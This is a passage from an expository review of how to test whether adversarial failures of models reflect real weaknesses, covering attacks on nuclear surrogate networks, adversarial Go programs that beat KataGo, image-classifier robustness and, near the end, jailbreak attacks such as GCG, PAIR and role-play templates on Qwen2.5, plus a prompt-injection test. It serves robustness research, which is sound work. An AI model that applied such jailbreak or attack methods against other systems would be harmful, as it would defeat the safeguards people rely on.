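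The clean programs show that the models didn't propose the action by themselves. The benign version is needed to check whether any extra text in the same place would have confused them. In this test, its added text matched the planted text in form, position and visibility. A match this close isn't always possible. In another test, the adversarial programs made one piece of evidence look like several. The benign versions had the same number of records, but their content was less closely related to the false claim, so Santos-Grueiro left them out of the main comparison.

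### Random changes to a nuclear surrogate model

A surrogate model is a neural network that approximates a slow physics simulation. In *Adversarial Vulnerabilities in Neural Operator Digital Twins*, Roy, Kobayashi and colleagues (2026) attacked four such networks that predict pressure and flow in a heat exchanger of a kind considered for advanced nuclear reactors. Each network takes 102 inputs, including the speed and temperature of the incoming fluid. The attack could replace one to ten of these inputs with other values in the normal range. An attack counted as successful if it changed the prediction by more than 30%.

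The team compared its attack with random changes to the same number of inputs, within the same range, on the same 310 test cases. The table gives some of the results.

| Network | Inputs changed | Success of random changes | Success of the search |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIMONet | 1 | 0.3% | 9.4% |
| S-DeepONet | 3 | 1.0% | 94.5% |
| NOMAD | 10 | 1.6% | 62.3% |
| POD-DeepONet | 10 | 8.7% | 29.6% |

Roy and colleagues conclude that the search exploits structural weaknesses rather than general instability. The gap between the search and random changes is wide in most rows, but the two methods didn't get the same number of tries. Each case got 50 random changes, while the search could test 18,000 candidates when it changed three inputs (120 in each of 150 rounds).

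The formula for repeated tries gives a rough idea of how much this could matter. The published random rates are all whole multiples of 1 in 310, so they probably count a case as broken if any of its 50 random changes worked. For S-DeepONet with three inputs changed, that would be 3 cases in 310. If every case were equally easy to break, 360 times as many random tries would break about 97% of them, slightly more than the search did. The cases surely differ, so the real figure would be lower, perhaps much lower. But the published baseline can't rule out that the search's larger number of tries explains most of the gap. When the attack changes a single input, the search has up to 6,000 tries. The same number of random tries would test each of the 102 inputs at about 59 different values, and would probably find nearly everything the search found.

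The low random rates are still informative about accidents. A sensor that drifts or breaks supplies one wrong value, whereas a deliberate search tries thousands and picks the worst, so these networks should rarely fail this badly by chance.

The attacks may also have changed the correct answer. Roy and colleagues measured how far the prediction moved from the network's own prediction for the original inputs. For three of the four networks, every successful single-input attack altered the speed or temperature of the incoming fluid, and the flow really does change when fluid enters faster. A prediction based on a falsified sensor reading is wrong for the actual plant, but an exact simulation given the same reading would be wrong too. Part of the 30% may therefore be a correct response to incorrect data.

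### Simple opponents for KataGo

In Go, the nearest thing to random noise is an opponent that follows a fixed script. Wang and colleagues wrote four such scripts. One plays random legal moves as close to the edge as it can, one fills the board in a spiral, one plays random moves anywhere, and one mirrors KataGo's last move across a diagonal. If KataGo passes when the script would win by ending the game, the script passes too.

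Before the team added the rule against early passing, the edge player, which has no understanding of Go, won 45% of its games against KataGo playing Black without search. That is almost half the 99.9% win rate of the trained pass-adversary. An earlier version of KataGo, from about a quarter of the way through its training, lost every game to both the edge player and the random player when it used no search. A failure that random moves can trigger every time looks more like ordinary error than a hidden weakness, and it had become less severe by the end of training.

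The team based the edge player's scripts on how the trained adversary played, so the edge player isn't a pure chance baseline. Knowledge from the search probably raised its win rate.

With at least 4 visits per move, KataGo did well against all four scripted opponents. The patched program did well against them even without search, losing only very occasionally to the mirror player. The cyclic adversary won all 1,048 of its games against the patched program, also without search, so nearly all of its success goes beyond what the scripted opponents achieved.

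That is strong evidence that simple play doesn't expose the cyclic weakness, but it doesn't show whether that weakness is a vulnerability or a gap in training. None of the scripts tries to surround a ring of stones, and scattered moves would rarely do so by chance. If KataGo misjudges rings only because it saw too few of them in training, these opponents would still lose. A stronger baseline would be a script that builds rings by a fixed recipe, without learning from KataGo's replies.

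### How many tests are enough

A success rate from a small test can differ a good deal from the rate that a much longer test would find. A 95% confidence interval gives a range for that long-run rate, calculated by a method that captures it in about 95% of repeated experiments. For s successes in n independent tests, with r = s/n and z = 1.96, the Wilson interval is

[ r + z²/2n ± z √( r(1 − r)/n + z²/4n² ) ] / (1 + z²/n)

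Wang and colleagues' cyclic adversary won 36 of 50 games (72%) against KataGo with ten million visits per move. The formula gives (0.758 ± 0.130) / 1.077, or a range of 58% to 83%, so the adversary almost certainly wins more than half of such games. The team uses another method, Clopper–Pearson, which usually gives slightly wider ranges. With one million visits, the adversary had won 82% of 50 games, for a range of 69% to 90%, so KataGo's apparent benefit from ten times as much search could easily be luck. The width of the range shrinks with the square root of the number of games, so halving it would take about 200 games.

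The same method gives a range of about 77% to 88% for the 160 plain requests that Chouldechova and colleagues repeated. The gap between plain repetition and the best jailbreak's 0.88 may therefore be partly due to chance, and the use of different judges could also contribute to it.

A measured failure rate of zero is also uncertain. In one of Beam's prompt-injection tests, two competing models resisted all 949 attempts, but the *Beam Model Technical Report* warns that this doesn't mean their true failure rate is zero. If the attempts were independent, the Wilson interval would extend to 0.4%. But they all used one fixed message on 97 user tasks, so they provide less information than 949 independent tests would, and none about attackers who adapt the message.

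Related tests tend to succeed or fail together, so the simple formula understates the uncertainty. Hu and colleagues allow for this in their main results by treating their 71 scenarios, rather than the individual questions, as the randomly sampled units. They also calculate an interval for the difference between the first proposal and the full search, which is 30.1 percentage points (interval 25.6 to 34.7). A comparison with a chance baseline likewise needs an interval for the excess over chance, and testing both conditions on the same inputs usually makes that interval narrower.

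Intervals can also reveal mistakes in a table. When all n tests succeed, the lower end of the Wilson interval is n / (n + 3.84), which is 98.8% for 310 tests. Roy and colleagues report that figure for S-DeepONet with ten inputs changed. With five inputs changed, the search also succeeded every time and the table also lists 310 cases, but they report 95.2%, which is the lower end for about 76 tests.

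## Do reference models fail in the same way?

A chance baseline measures how much the search contributes to a model's failures, but it doesn't show whether another model would have done better. Testers need a reference model for that, meaning another model given the same test. If a much weaker model withstands an attack that defeats a stronger one, too little training overall is a poor explanation for the failure. One unlucky training run is also a poor explanation if every comparable model fails.

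### Beating KataGo without playing good Go

A program could beat KataGo simply by being better at Go. That would show only that KataGo had room to improve, and Wang and colleagues say they would hesitate to call it an attack. They look instead for a non-transitive loop, as in rock-paper-scissors, in which the adversary beats KataGo, KataGo beats a baseline player, and the baseline player beats the adversary. Differences in general skill can't produce such a loop, so it suggests that the adversary is exploiting a specific weakness.

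They also count the computation the adversary uses in training and during a game. Otherwise, someone could train KataGo for longer or let it search more deeply and call the result an adversary.

The cyclic adversary does well on both tests. It won 97.3% of games against KataGo at 4,096 visits per move and 72% at ten million, where KataGo needs over an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware. The adversary used only 600 visits and gained nothing from more. Its network needed about a fiftieth as much computation as KataGo's to evaluate a position. Training the adversary took the equivalent of about 2,223 days on one V100, a graphics processor for AI work, compared with at least 15,881 days for KataGo, a ratio of 14.0%. An earlier version, trained with only 7.6% as much computation as KataGo, won 94% of games at 4,096 visits against KataGo with the rule against early passing. These figures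 measure how much computation an attacker needs to find the weakness once KataGo exists. They don't show how much KataGo would have needed to discover it by itself, because the adversary could query KataGo's network throughout its training.

There is less evidence for the last part of the loop, that a human can beat the adversary. Tony Wang, the paper's first author and a Go novice, played two games against the cyclic adversary and won by 36.5 and 65.5 points, according to *Human games*, a page on the project's website. The adversary's search modeled its opponent as KataGo. The team predicts that an accurate model of Wang wouldn't have changed the result, since the attack transfers poorly even between some versions of KataGo.

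Two games are informative here because general skill would predict such a lopsided result. Elo ratings, a standard measure of playing strength, predict that a player who is d points ahead wins this share of games:

1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

The adversary's 97.3% win rate against KataGo corresponds to a lead of about 620 Elo points. Wang and colleagues estimate that even at 512 visits, KataGo is more than 600 points ahead of the top human player. If a single Elo scale described all players, the adversary would be over 1,200 points ahead of the best human, who would win fewer than one game in a thousand against it. Yet a novice won both games against the adversary. The estimate of KataGo's strength comes from a chain of matches between programs, so it assumes the same transitivity that the adversary violates. However, the error would have to be very large to change the conclusion.

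The loop could still result from a gap in training coverage, since a player who had never seen a ring could lose to a ring specialist and still beat everyone else.

### Earlier versions of KataGo

KataGo's developer has published checkpoints, the networks saved throughout its training. They are convenient reference models because they are the same program with less training. Wang and colleagues compared the latest network with checkpoint 127, from about a quarter of the way through training, and checkpoint 39, from very early on. All three played without search and with the rule against early passing. An attack that worked on the latest network carried over well to checkpoint 127 but not to checkpoint 39. An attack that beat checkpoint 39 did poorly against the two later networks.

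Checkpoint 39 had trained on 6.6 million rows of data, about 1/440 as many as the latest network. If KataGo lost to the cyclic attack because it had trained too little overall, checkpoint 39 should have been the easiest of the three to beat. Wang and colleagues conclude that different checkpoints have their own weaknesses.

A weak program might also resist the attack simply because it rarely builds a large ring. Wang and colleagues raise this problem when they ask whether more search makes KataGo more robust. They give the analogy of a person who dislikes mushrooms and so is unlikely to eat a poisonous one, even if they are bad at telling poisonous mushrooms from safe ones.

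The team solved this by starting from fixed positions. A Go expert on the team took ten games that KataGo had lost at 1,600 visits and found the last point in each where it could still have won. The team then gave KataGo more search from that point. At 500,000 visits, it chose a winning move in eight of the ten positions. But in all five positions taken from games it had lost at one million visits, it chose a losing move even with a billion visits. By the time of those games, the adversary had trained against opponents with more search and had learned to set traps further ahead. In samples of 25 games, KataGo's decisive mistake came an average of 8.4 moves before the capture when it had ten million visits, compared with 6.4 when it had far fewer.

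Every comparison starts from the same board, so KataGo's habits earlier in the game can't affect the result. The samples are small, but they suggest that search helps a lot without removing the underlying misjudgement. The same method could show whether checkpoint 39 evaluates rings more accurately.

### Other Go programs and a human attacker

Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo are separately developed Go programs that also learned by self-play and reached superhuman strength. Wang and colleagues ran the cyclic adversary against both without further training. It won 8 of 132 games (6.1%) against Leela Zero and 5 of 142 (3.5%) against ELF OpenGo. The 95% Wilson intervals are 3% to 12% and 1.5% to 8%, respectively.

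Although these rates are much lower than 97.3%, the right comparison is with the rate that the adversary's general playing strength would predict, which is practically zero. By the Elo formula, someone who won 3.5% of games against the world's top player would be about 575 points behind. On the team's figures, that is still good enough for the world's top 300, whereas the adversary loses to a novice. The adversary was also at a disadvantage in these games because its search predicted KataGo's moves instead of its actual opponent's. The wins are therefore good evidence that the weakness isn't peculiar to KataGo, but the rates are a poor measure of how severe it is in the other two programs.

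A human attacker can adapt to each program. Kellin Pelrine, the team's Go expert, studied the adversary's games and then used its strategy without computer help. *Human games* reports that he beat both KataGo and Leela Zero at 100,000 visits, a setting at which they normally play far better than any human. Against Leela Zero at 4,096 visits, he won six of nine games. He also won 14 of 15 games against JBXKata005, then the strongest program available on the online Go server KGS. In the game he lost, he captured the ring, but the program had enough points elsewhere to win.

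Pelrine even won after giving JBXKata005 nine extra stones at the start, enough for a top human player to beat virtually anyone. His results make it unlikely that the adversary depends on an exact sequence of moves that works against only one network, because he had learned a general plan and it worked on programs whose networks he couldn't query while he played. JBXKata005 is a version of KataGo, though, so Leela Zero is the more independent test.

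### Changing the network's design

All of these programs use a convolutional neural network, which builds up its evaluation of the board from small neighbouring patches. KataGo's developer proposed that such a network might learn a local procedure for deciding whether a group of stones is safe, and that this procedure fails on larger groups. If so, a vision transformer might not have the problem, because it lets distant parts of the board exchange information directly.

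Tseng and colleagues trained a Go program that uses a vision transformer. Their recipe was similar to KataGo's, and they trained the program only on games it played against itself. They estimate that it matches the best human professionals at 32,768 visits. At 65,536 visits, it won two of three games against professionals.

The original cyclic adversary, with no further training, beat the new program in 2.5% of games at 512 visits. After further training, it won 78% of games at 65,536 visits. The program misjudged rings on boards as small as 11 by 11. *Vision transformer*, another page on the project's website, reports that Pelrine also beat the program with a cyclic attack at 65,536 visits.

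So a convolutional network isn't necessary for the weakness. The new program had only 563 V100 days of training and may not have had time to learn about rings, which could support the undertraining view. But KataGo had about 28 times as much training, and the original attack beat it more often than it beat the new program. Tseng and colleagues don't rule out that a much deeper transformer, or some other design, would solve the problem. They consider self-play a likely remaining cause.

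One of the professional games gives that idea a little support. Ryan Li, a 4-dan professional, beat the new program after choosing the "flying dagger", a complicated opening pattern that had troubled earlier Go programs. KataGo's developer had dealt with it by adding handmade positions to the training data, but the new program's data had no such positions. Li agreed to avoid the pattern in a rematch, and the program won. A single loss is weak evidence, but we would expect it if self-play tends to leave the same gaps regardless of the network being trained.

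### Measuring how badly a player can lose

The cyclic attack shows how much a program's record against ordinary opponents can hide. Game theorists have a measure for this, exploitability, which is how far a player falls short of perfect play when it faces the opponent that does best against it. Suppose one player's gain is always the other's loss. Let v* be the average result that perfect play guarantees, let π be a player's policy (its way of choosing moves), and let b(π) be the best possible opponent for that policy. Then

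exploitability of π = v* − v(π, b(π))

where v(π, b(π)) is the average result of π against that opponent. In games where the two sides differ, researchers average this over both.

In rock-paper-scissors, if a win counts as 1 and a loss as −1, v* is 0. If a player chooses rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each, an opponent who always plays paper wins half the games, draws a quarter and loses a quarter, for an average of 0.25. The first player's exploitability is therefore 0.25. The same player breaks even against someone who picks at random, so a match between those two would not reveal the weakness.

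Nobody can calculate exploitability exactly for a game as large as Go. *Approximate Exploitability* (Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues, 2020) estimates it by freezing the player and training a new opponent against that player. This is essentially what Wang and colleagues did to KataGo. The new opponent may not be the best possible one, so the estimate is a lower bound. In Leduc poker, a card game small enough for exploitability to be calculated exactly, the method recovered 93% of a trained player's exploitability.

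In games without chance or hidden information, such as chess and Go, even an exact measure of exploitability would not be very informative. Timbers and colleagues point out that a strong chess program that loses to one clever line of play is exactly as exploitable as a program that always resigns. They suggest measuring how much training an opponent needs before it starts to win, which is a good reason to count the attacker's computation, as Wang and colleagues do.

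Timbers and colleagues also attacked a replica of AlphaZero, the DeepMind program whose training method KataGo builds on. Wang and colleagues, citing a later version of that work, give the attack's win rate as 90% against the replica without search and 65% at 800 visits. They estimate that the replica's strength at 800 visits is between that of the world's top 300 human players and slightly superhuman. They conclude that the vulnerability comes from AlphaZero-style training as a whole and not from a bug in one program. But the exploit that Timbers and colleagues described in 2020 relied on scoring at the end of the game, much like the pass attack, and did not involve rings. Together, the two attacks show that separately written programs of this type have weaknesses that a trained opponent can find, but they don't show that the programs share the same weakness.

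The method can also miss a weakness. In chess, the new opponent learned to beat a version of the replica saved after 50,000 training steps, but not versions saved after 100,000 or more. Timbers and colleagues suspect that the new opponent never won a first game against these later versions and so had nothing to learn from. If so, its failure doesn't show that more training fixed the weakness. Wang and colleagues dealt with this problem by starting their adversary against early versions of KataGo and moving on to a stronger one each time it was winning often enough.

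### Players of similar strength can differ in exploitability

*Unsound Search with Policy and Value Networks* (Rubin, 2026) studied Legends of Code and Magic, a card game for testing AI programs. The reigning champion, ByteRL, chooses its moves directly from a neural network. Rubin's agent also searches, guessing the opponent's hidden cards many times and averaging the results. In one version, it won 50.5% of its games against ByteRL, so the two looked evenly matched.

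Rubin then froze each player and trained a new opponent against it. The new opponent won 90.1% of games against ByteRL but only 61.9% against Rubin's agent, a difference of 28 percentage points. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the agent played under different conditions in the even match, where it made 64 guesses about the hidden cards and didn't know its opponent's deck. In the exploitability test, it made 16 guesses and knew the deck. Knowing the deck raised its win rate against ByteRL to 59.6% in a separate test. With 64 guesses in the exploitability test, the difference from ByteRL shrank to 21 points. An advantage of about ten points in ordinary play seems too small to explain all of that difference, so exploitability probably differs between players of similar strength.

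If so, a tester can't use a model's ordinary strength alone to predict how it will do under attack. The tester also has to run a fresh attack on a reference model of the same strength.

Estimates of this kind can also be used to test whether self-play is at fault, by changing the training method and keeping the game the same. *GARIP* (Savcı, 2026) compares ordinary self-play with several alternatives. Savcı's own method, also called GARIP, trains the player against an average of its past policies and keeps its current policy close to that average. This is meant to prevent cycling, in which the player learns to beat its latest opponent and forgets how to beat earlier ones. The table shows how often a newly trained opponent beat the frozen player, averaged over eight training runs.

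| Game | Trained by ordinary self-play | Trained with GARIP |
|---|---|---|
| Connect Four | 79% | 43% |
| Othello | 94% | 55% |
| Animal Shogi | 25% | 43% |
| Hex | 93% | 92% |

In Connect Four and Othello, the training method made a large difference. In Animal Shogi, a small relative of chess, the result was reversed, and the player trained by ordinary self-play also beat the GARIP player directly. Savcı explains this by showing that ordinary self-play improved steadily in Animal Shogi instead of cycling. In Hex, all the players were so easy to beat that the comparison couldn't distinguish between them, which Savcı attributes to a learning method too weak for the game. A failure that every reference model shares can therefore also mean that all of them are undertrained.

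These players were small networks without search, so they are only indirect evidence about KataGo. But they show that ordinary self-play can leave a player exploitable in some games where another method does much better with a similar amount of training.

### Allowing for clean accuracy

Researchers can test hundreds of image classifiers on the same pictures, but the classifiers differ in clean accuracy, which makes their robustness hard to compare. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) gives an example. One classifier gets 80% right on the standard test and 75% on a new set of images, while another gets 90% and 76%. The second is slightly better on the new images, but its accuracy fell by 14 points, compared with only 5 for the first.

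To compare them, a tester needs to know how far an ordinary classifier's accuracy would have fallen. Taori and colleagues define effective robustness as

ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f))

Here acc₁ is the classifier's accuracy on the standard test, acc₂ is its accuracy on the new images, and β is the accuracy on the new images expected of an ordinary classifier with the same standard accuracy. Suppose ordinary classifiers that score 80% on the standard test usually get 70% on the new images, and those that score 90% usually get 80%. The first classifier is then 5 points better than expected and the second is 4 points worse.

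Taori and colleagues tested 204 classifiers under 213 conditions and estimated β from 78 with ordinary training. On ImageNetV2, a new set of photographs collected to reproduce the original ImageNet test, standard accuracy predicted the new accuracy almost perfectly. Many methods that seemed to improve robustness had only made classifiers generally more accurate. The main exception was training on larger and more varied collections of images, which gave an effective robustness of up to 2.1 points on sets like this one. Quantity alone wasn't enough, since one classifier trained on 300 million images scored −0.23.

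A positive effective robustness score isn't always an improvement. On one set of video frames, adversarially trained classifiers averaged 6.7 points. But those built on a common network, ResNet-50, were 8.5 points less accurate on the difficult frames than the same network with ordinary training. They had lost so much standard accuracy that even a poor result exceeded the accuracy predicted from it. Taori and colleagues therefore also report the direct difference in accuracy on the difficult frames, which they call relative robustness.

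The same calculation could help diagnose a failure under attack. A model that does about as badly as its clean accuracy predicts need not have an unusual weakness, but if it does much worse than other models with the same clean accuracy, low accuracy doesn't explain the failure. The prediction is useless when the attack is so strong that every ordinary model scores close to zero, as happens under AutoAttack.

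The way testers choose inputs can also distort the comparison. ImageNet-A is a collection of photographs that a ResNet-50 classified wrongly. Classifiers less accurate than ResNet-50 do little better than guessing on it, while among more accurate ones the score rises steeply with standard accuracy. Taori and colleagues attribute this abrupt change to how the collection was built. Inputs from an attack on one model raise the same problem because the attacker selected inputs on which that model fails, so a fair comparison has to attack each reference model separately.

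### Training the same model again

The closest possible reference model is the same model retrained with a different random seed, the number that sets the random parts of training, such as the starting parameters and the order of the examples. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) uses these retrained copies to distinguish two causes of failure.

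The first is a conflict between the training data and the task. One skin cancer classifier relied heavily on the ink marks that surgeons had drawn around suspicious spots. Those marks helped predict cancer in the training photographs, so any model that learned the data well would tend to use them. Copies trained with different seeds should therefore all have the same defect.

The second cause is underspecification, which means the training data don't determine which of several patterns the model should use. Copies trained with different seeds can then have equally good clean accuracy but behave differently on unusual inputs. D'Amour and colleagues retrained models for computer vision, medical imaging, language and health records, changing only arbitrary details such as the seed. In every area, copies that did equally well on ordinary test data differed on tests designed to expose particular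 weaknesses. A failure in one copy may therefore be much milder in another.

When the test is an attack, each copy needs a new attack, as after any other retraining. For example, Nakkiran's image changes hardly ever fooled a newly trained copy, but a new search might have found changes that did.

Differences between seeds also make it harder to say that one model is more robust than another. *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025) adds this source of variation to a statistical test for medical imaging models and finds that it raises the amount of evidence needed to call one model better. A made-up example shows why. Suppose an attack succeeds on 45% of 1,000 inputs for one model and 40% of another 1,000 for a second model. The standard error of the difference is 2.2 points, so a gap of 5 points looks larger than chance would usually produce. But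 if retraining with a new seed typically moves each rate by 2 points, the standard error rises to

√(2.2² + 2² + 2²) ≈ 3.6 points

The gap is now only 1.4 standard errors, which could easily be luck. Testing more inputs would reduce only the first term. Reducing the other two requires training several copies of each model.

If several copies fail equally often under fresh attacks, the cause is probably something they share rather than one bad training run. It could be the data, the network's design, the training method or the test itself. To check whether it is the data, the experimenter can change only the design, then change only the data. If the failure persists with the new design but disappears with the new data, the data is probably the cause. Checking that people get the disputed inputs right also helps, since wrong labels would make every model appear to fail.

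Applying this to Go is harder because the programs produce their own training data. KataGo, Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and the vision transformer each learned from different games, so their shared weakness can't come from a defect in one common dataset. But they all learned from self-play, which may have produced too few rings to learn from or taught the programs a poor way of judging them. Comparing finished programs can't separate these two explanations, so an experimenter has to change what a program trains on.

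## Does more data or longer training remove the failure?

If a model fails because it had too little training, more training should help. To test this with a plain retraining control, the experimenter keeps the network's design and the test fixed and trains several copies, each on more ordinary data (data not produced by an attack) or for more steps than the last. The experimenter then plots each copy's clean error (its error rate on unaltered inputs) and attacked error (its error rate under a fresh attack).

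### Reading the two curves

Training on a larger dataset usually also means training for more steps, so testing the effect of each requires separate runs. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (Prach and Lampert, 2024) kept total computation constant. When the training set was cut to a tenth, the model trained for ten times as many epochs, so any gain from a larger set had to come from the data. Training for longer on the same dataset tests the effect of more steps.

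If error under attack falls steadily as the amount of data grows, the model had too little of that kind of data. Part of the fall may only reflect lower clean error, so the plot should also show the attack success rate on inputs the model gets right without the attack.

If clean error falls while attacked error stays flat, the extra data did not remove the weakness, though the model may still lack another kind of data. The curve can also look flat because the attack is strong enough to defeat every model tested, so it helps to test several attack strengths. KataGo's checkpoints suggest a flat curve, since new adversaries beat both a very early network and the latest one.

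The curves can also diverge, with attacked error rising as training continues, in which case too few steps can't be the cause. This happened with Nakkiran's network, which became fragile as it memorised wrong labels.

### Training on 66 million curves

Natural photographs are poorly suited to this control because the supply is limited and some labels are doubtful. Kindermans and Staats avoided both problems in *When adversarial examples are excusable* by generating their own images. Each 60-by-60-pixel image shows one curve, and the network must decide whether the curve crosses itself. A program draws 1,200 random numbers, converts them into 100 points on a curve, joins the points with straight segments and checks whether any segments cross. The labels are therefore exact, and the program can produce as many images as the experimenter wants.

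They trained a ResNet-34, a common image network, for the same number of steps on datasets of different sizes. Accuracy on new curves was 89.35% with about 33,000 training images, 97.95% with about 2 million and 98.75% with 66 million. In the largest run, the network never saw the same image twice. Always answering "doesn't cross" would score about 65%.

By the usual checks, the network was very well trained. Of its remaining mistakes, 53% were on hard images, where a tiny change to the underlying numbers would have changed the right answer. About 6% of images in general were that hard. The network also scored 98.72% on curves from a different generator.

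Kindermans and Staats then attacked this network with PGD, allowing a change with an L2 norm of up to 0.15. Spread evenly over the 3,600 pixels, that is a change of 0.0025 per pixel, which people can hardly see. Accuracy fell to 12.86%, and the network now failed on easy images as often as on hard ones. Increasing the training data 2,000-fold from 33,000 images cut clean error by 88%. Attacked error would have fallen only from 100% to 87%, even if the network trained on 33,000 images had failed on every attacked image.

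### Attacks on and off the data manifold

Most possible arrangements of 3,600 pixels look like static. The tiny fraction that the program can draw is called the data manifold. An off-manifold attack changes the pixels directly and usually leaves faint marks that no genuine curve would have. An on-manifold attack changes the 1,200 underlying numbers and redraws the image, so the result is always a genuine curve.

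Kindermans and Staats ran PGD on the numbers underlying each curve at nine strengths and recomputed the correct answer after each change. The most effective strength lowered accuracy only to 94.8%. Stronger attacks lowered it less, partly because large changes often made the curve easier to classify. A better search might lower the 94.8% a little, because PGD optimized only for reversing the network's original answer and sometimes changed the curve so much that the new answer was correct.

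Next, they trained a network on curves after adding random noise with a standard deviation of 0.08 to every pixel. Under the same pixel attack, this network got 92.84% right, making 92% fewer errors than without the noise. A typical noisy image lies 4.8 from the original, which is 32 times the attack's maximum distance. The training data now covered the region around each curve, and most of the remaining errors were on hard images.

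Both main views are partly right about this result. The failure came from missing training data, as the undertraining view holds, and the network's design was good enough once it had that data. But the missing images were noisy ones, which the ordinary data supply doesn't contain. Millions more clean curves would have added almost no information about the right answer just off the manifold. A developer who tracked only clean accuracy would have had no reason to add noisy images, and one who kept adding clean images might have concluded that more data couldn't help.

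Noise training did far less for CIFAR-10, where it left accuracy under AutoAttack near zero. The size of the attack probably explains much of the difference, since the usual CIFAR-10 attack can change an image more than ten times as much as this one can.

Kindermans and Staats also repeated the experiment at 120 by 120 pixels. Clean accuracy rose to 99.59%, and the best on-manifold attack lowered it only to 98.62%. But without noise training, the network was more vulnerable to pixel attacks than it had been with the smaller images. With noise training, accuracy was 96.50% under an attack of length 0.15. When an image has four times as many pixels, an attack must be twice as long to change each pixel by the same amount. At length 0.30, accuracy was 88.52%, below the 92.84% for the smaller images. The region around the manifold grows very quickly with the number of pixels, so they don't expect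 noise training to keep working at ever higher resolutions.

They doubt that the result carries over fully to photographs. Their training set was about 55 times the size of ImageNet, and ImageNet's labels can be ambiguous, as when a picture shows a dog beside a pile of cherries. They expect that networks trained on a larger and cleaner ImageNet would still be vulnerable to attack, although noise training would become somewhat more effective.

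### The same pattern with fewer images

Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018), in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, had earlier plotted both curves on a smaller scale. They trained and attacked five networks at each of several training set sizes, from 250 to 40,000 images. The images were printed letters from 1,000 fonts, handwritten characters and pictures of clothing. With more training images, clean error fell and on-manifold attacks succeeded less often, most clearly for the printed letters and handwritten characters. The success rate of ordinary pixel attacks hardly changed. Stutz and colleagues conclude that on-manifold failures are ordinary errors, while resistance to pixel attacks is largely independent of how well the network has learned the task.

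Their pixel attack could change each pixel by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is enough to hide a modest improvement. But in a further test on photographs of faces, they measured the average size of the change that fooled the network and reached the same conclusion.

For photographs, researchers can only approximate the manifold, and their results conflict. *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning* (2021) found that off-manifold attacks on CIFAR-10 needed much smaller changes than on-manifold ones, which is consistent with the experiments on curves and letters. *Understanding Adversarial Robustness Against On-manifold Adversarial Examples* (2022) found that its approximate on-manifold attacks succeeded more often than off-manifold ones. The papers may disagree because they approximate the manifold differently, so the clear division between the two kinds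 of failure is well supported only where the experimenter controls how the images are made.

### When longer training makes things worse

After a certain point, further adversarial training often increases error under attack on test images while still reducing it on training images. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) found this in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*. The table gives error under attack on test images at its lowest and at the end of training.

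| Dataset | Largest change per colour value | Lowest attacked error | Attacked error at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 8/255 | 39.0% | 45.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 43.2% | 51.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 71.9% | 78.6% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 62.7% | 85.5% |

This pattern, called robust overfitting, suggests that the networks had too few examples rather than too few training steps. It can also distort comparisons between training methods. TRADES, a newer method, had reported an error of 43.4% under attack on CIFAR-10, apparently much better than adversarial training with PGD. Rice and colleagues matched that error by stopping PGD training early. If one network is saved at its best point and another is trained to the end, the difference between them may therefore reflect only when each developer stopped.

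*Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* (2020) found a smaller effect. Training for 400 epochs instead of 200 lowered accuracy under attack by 0.64 percentage points, and longer training brought no benefit even with additional data. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) reports the problem again on CIFAR-10, though it is milder when the attack may change each colour value by only 2/255.

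### Larger datasets for image classifiers

Among existing vision models, the apparent benefit of more data comes mostly from model size. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* found that, across its 36 models, ten times as much data was associated with an attack success rate about three points lower. After the paper separated the effect of data from that of model size, the reduction from ten times as much data was 0.46 points, while ten times as many parameters lowered the rate by 12.5 points.

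This study compared finished models with different designs, so it is weaker evidence than a retraining control. Among CLIP models with the same design, those trained on more images were almost always more robust. The researchers say that gradient-based attacks, which they didn't use, might show a different trend.

Prach and Lampert ran a proper retraining control on CIFAR-10, using networks whose robustness can be guaranteed without relying on the strength of an attack. The output of these networks can never change by more than the input does, so if the right class leads every other class by more than √2·ε, no input change of length ε can change the predicted class. Certified robust accuracy is the share of test images with such a lead. Prach and Lampert set ε to 36/255, or about 0.14.

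Each doubling of the training set added about five points of certified accuracy, which reached 62% with all 50,000 images. Training longer on the same images helped much less, and the gains levelled off. The networks could fit the training images almost perfectly, even with the robustness guarantee, so they were limited by the number of examples rather than by their design.

Prach and Lampert also found why ordinary training can produce an accurate network that isn't robust. They removed the 512 directions in which CIFAR-10 images vary most, leaving about 2% of the variation. An ordinary network trained on the rest still classified 85% of test images correctly, but a network with the guarantee reached a certified accuracy of only 9%, even on its training images. The faint patterns that remained resemble the fragile features that Ilyas and colleagues described. A robust network has to rely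 on other patterns, which take more examples to learn (exponentially more in Prach and Lampert's artificial task).

So additional ordinary images improve robustness when the training method also optimizes for it. Otherwise they mostly improve clean accuracy, as with the curves and letters. Current work on adversarial training combines extra data with a robust training method. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) trains on up to 50 million synthetic images for CIFAR-10 and 4 million for ImageNet, and also uses the image generator to shape the classifier's internal representations.

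The quality of synthetic images affects how much they help. Bartoldson and colleagues trained networks of eight sizes, from 6 million to 316 million parameters, on 5 million to 100 million synthetic images. With good images, the best use of ten times as much computation was to make the network about 3.6 times larger and the dataset 2.7 times larger. With poor images, the dataset should become only 1.9 times larger. Network size and dataset size were poorly balanced in the previous record holder. A network a third of its size, trained with the same computation, was one point more accurate under AutoAttack. Some of what looks like a shortage of data or computation may therefore be a poor balance between network size and dataset size.

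### Larger language models

Few developers can retrain a large language model repeatedly, so most studies compare models of different sizes from the same family. In *Risk Under Pressure*, Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026) tested three sizes of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 on 200 harmful requests. They also tested Tulu 3, an open 8-billion-parameter model, after successive stages of training. They used three attacks. GCG uses the model's gradients to find a string of tokens to add to the request, PAIR has another language model rewrite the request, and JailBroken applies ready-made templates such as role-play. The table shows how often each attack succeeded within ten steps.

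| Model | GCG | PAIR | JailBroken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion parameters | 99% | 99% | 99% |
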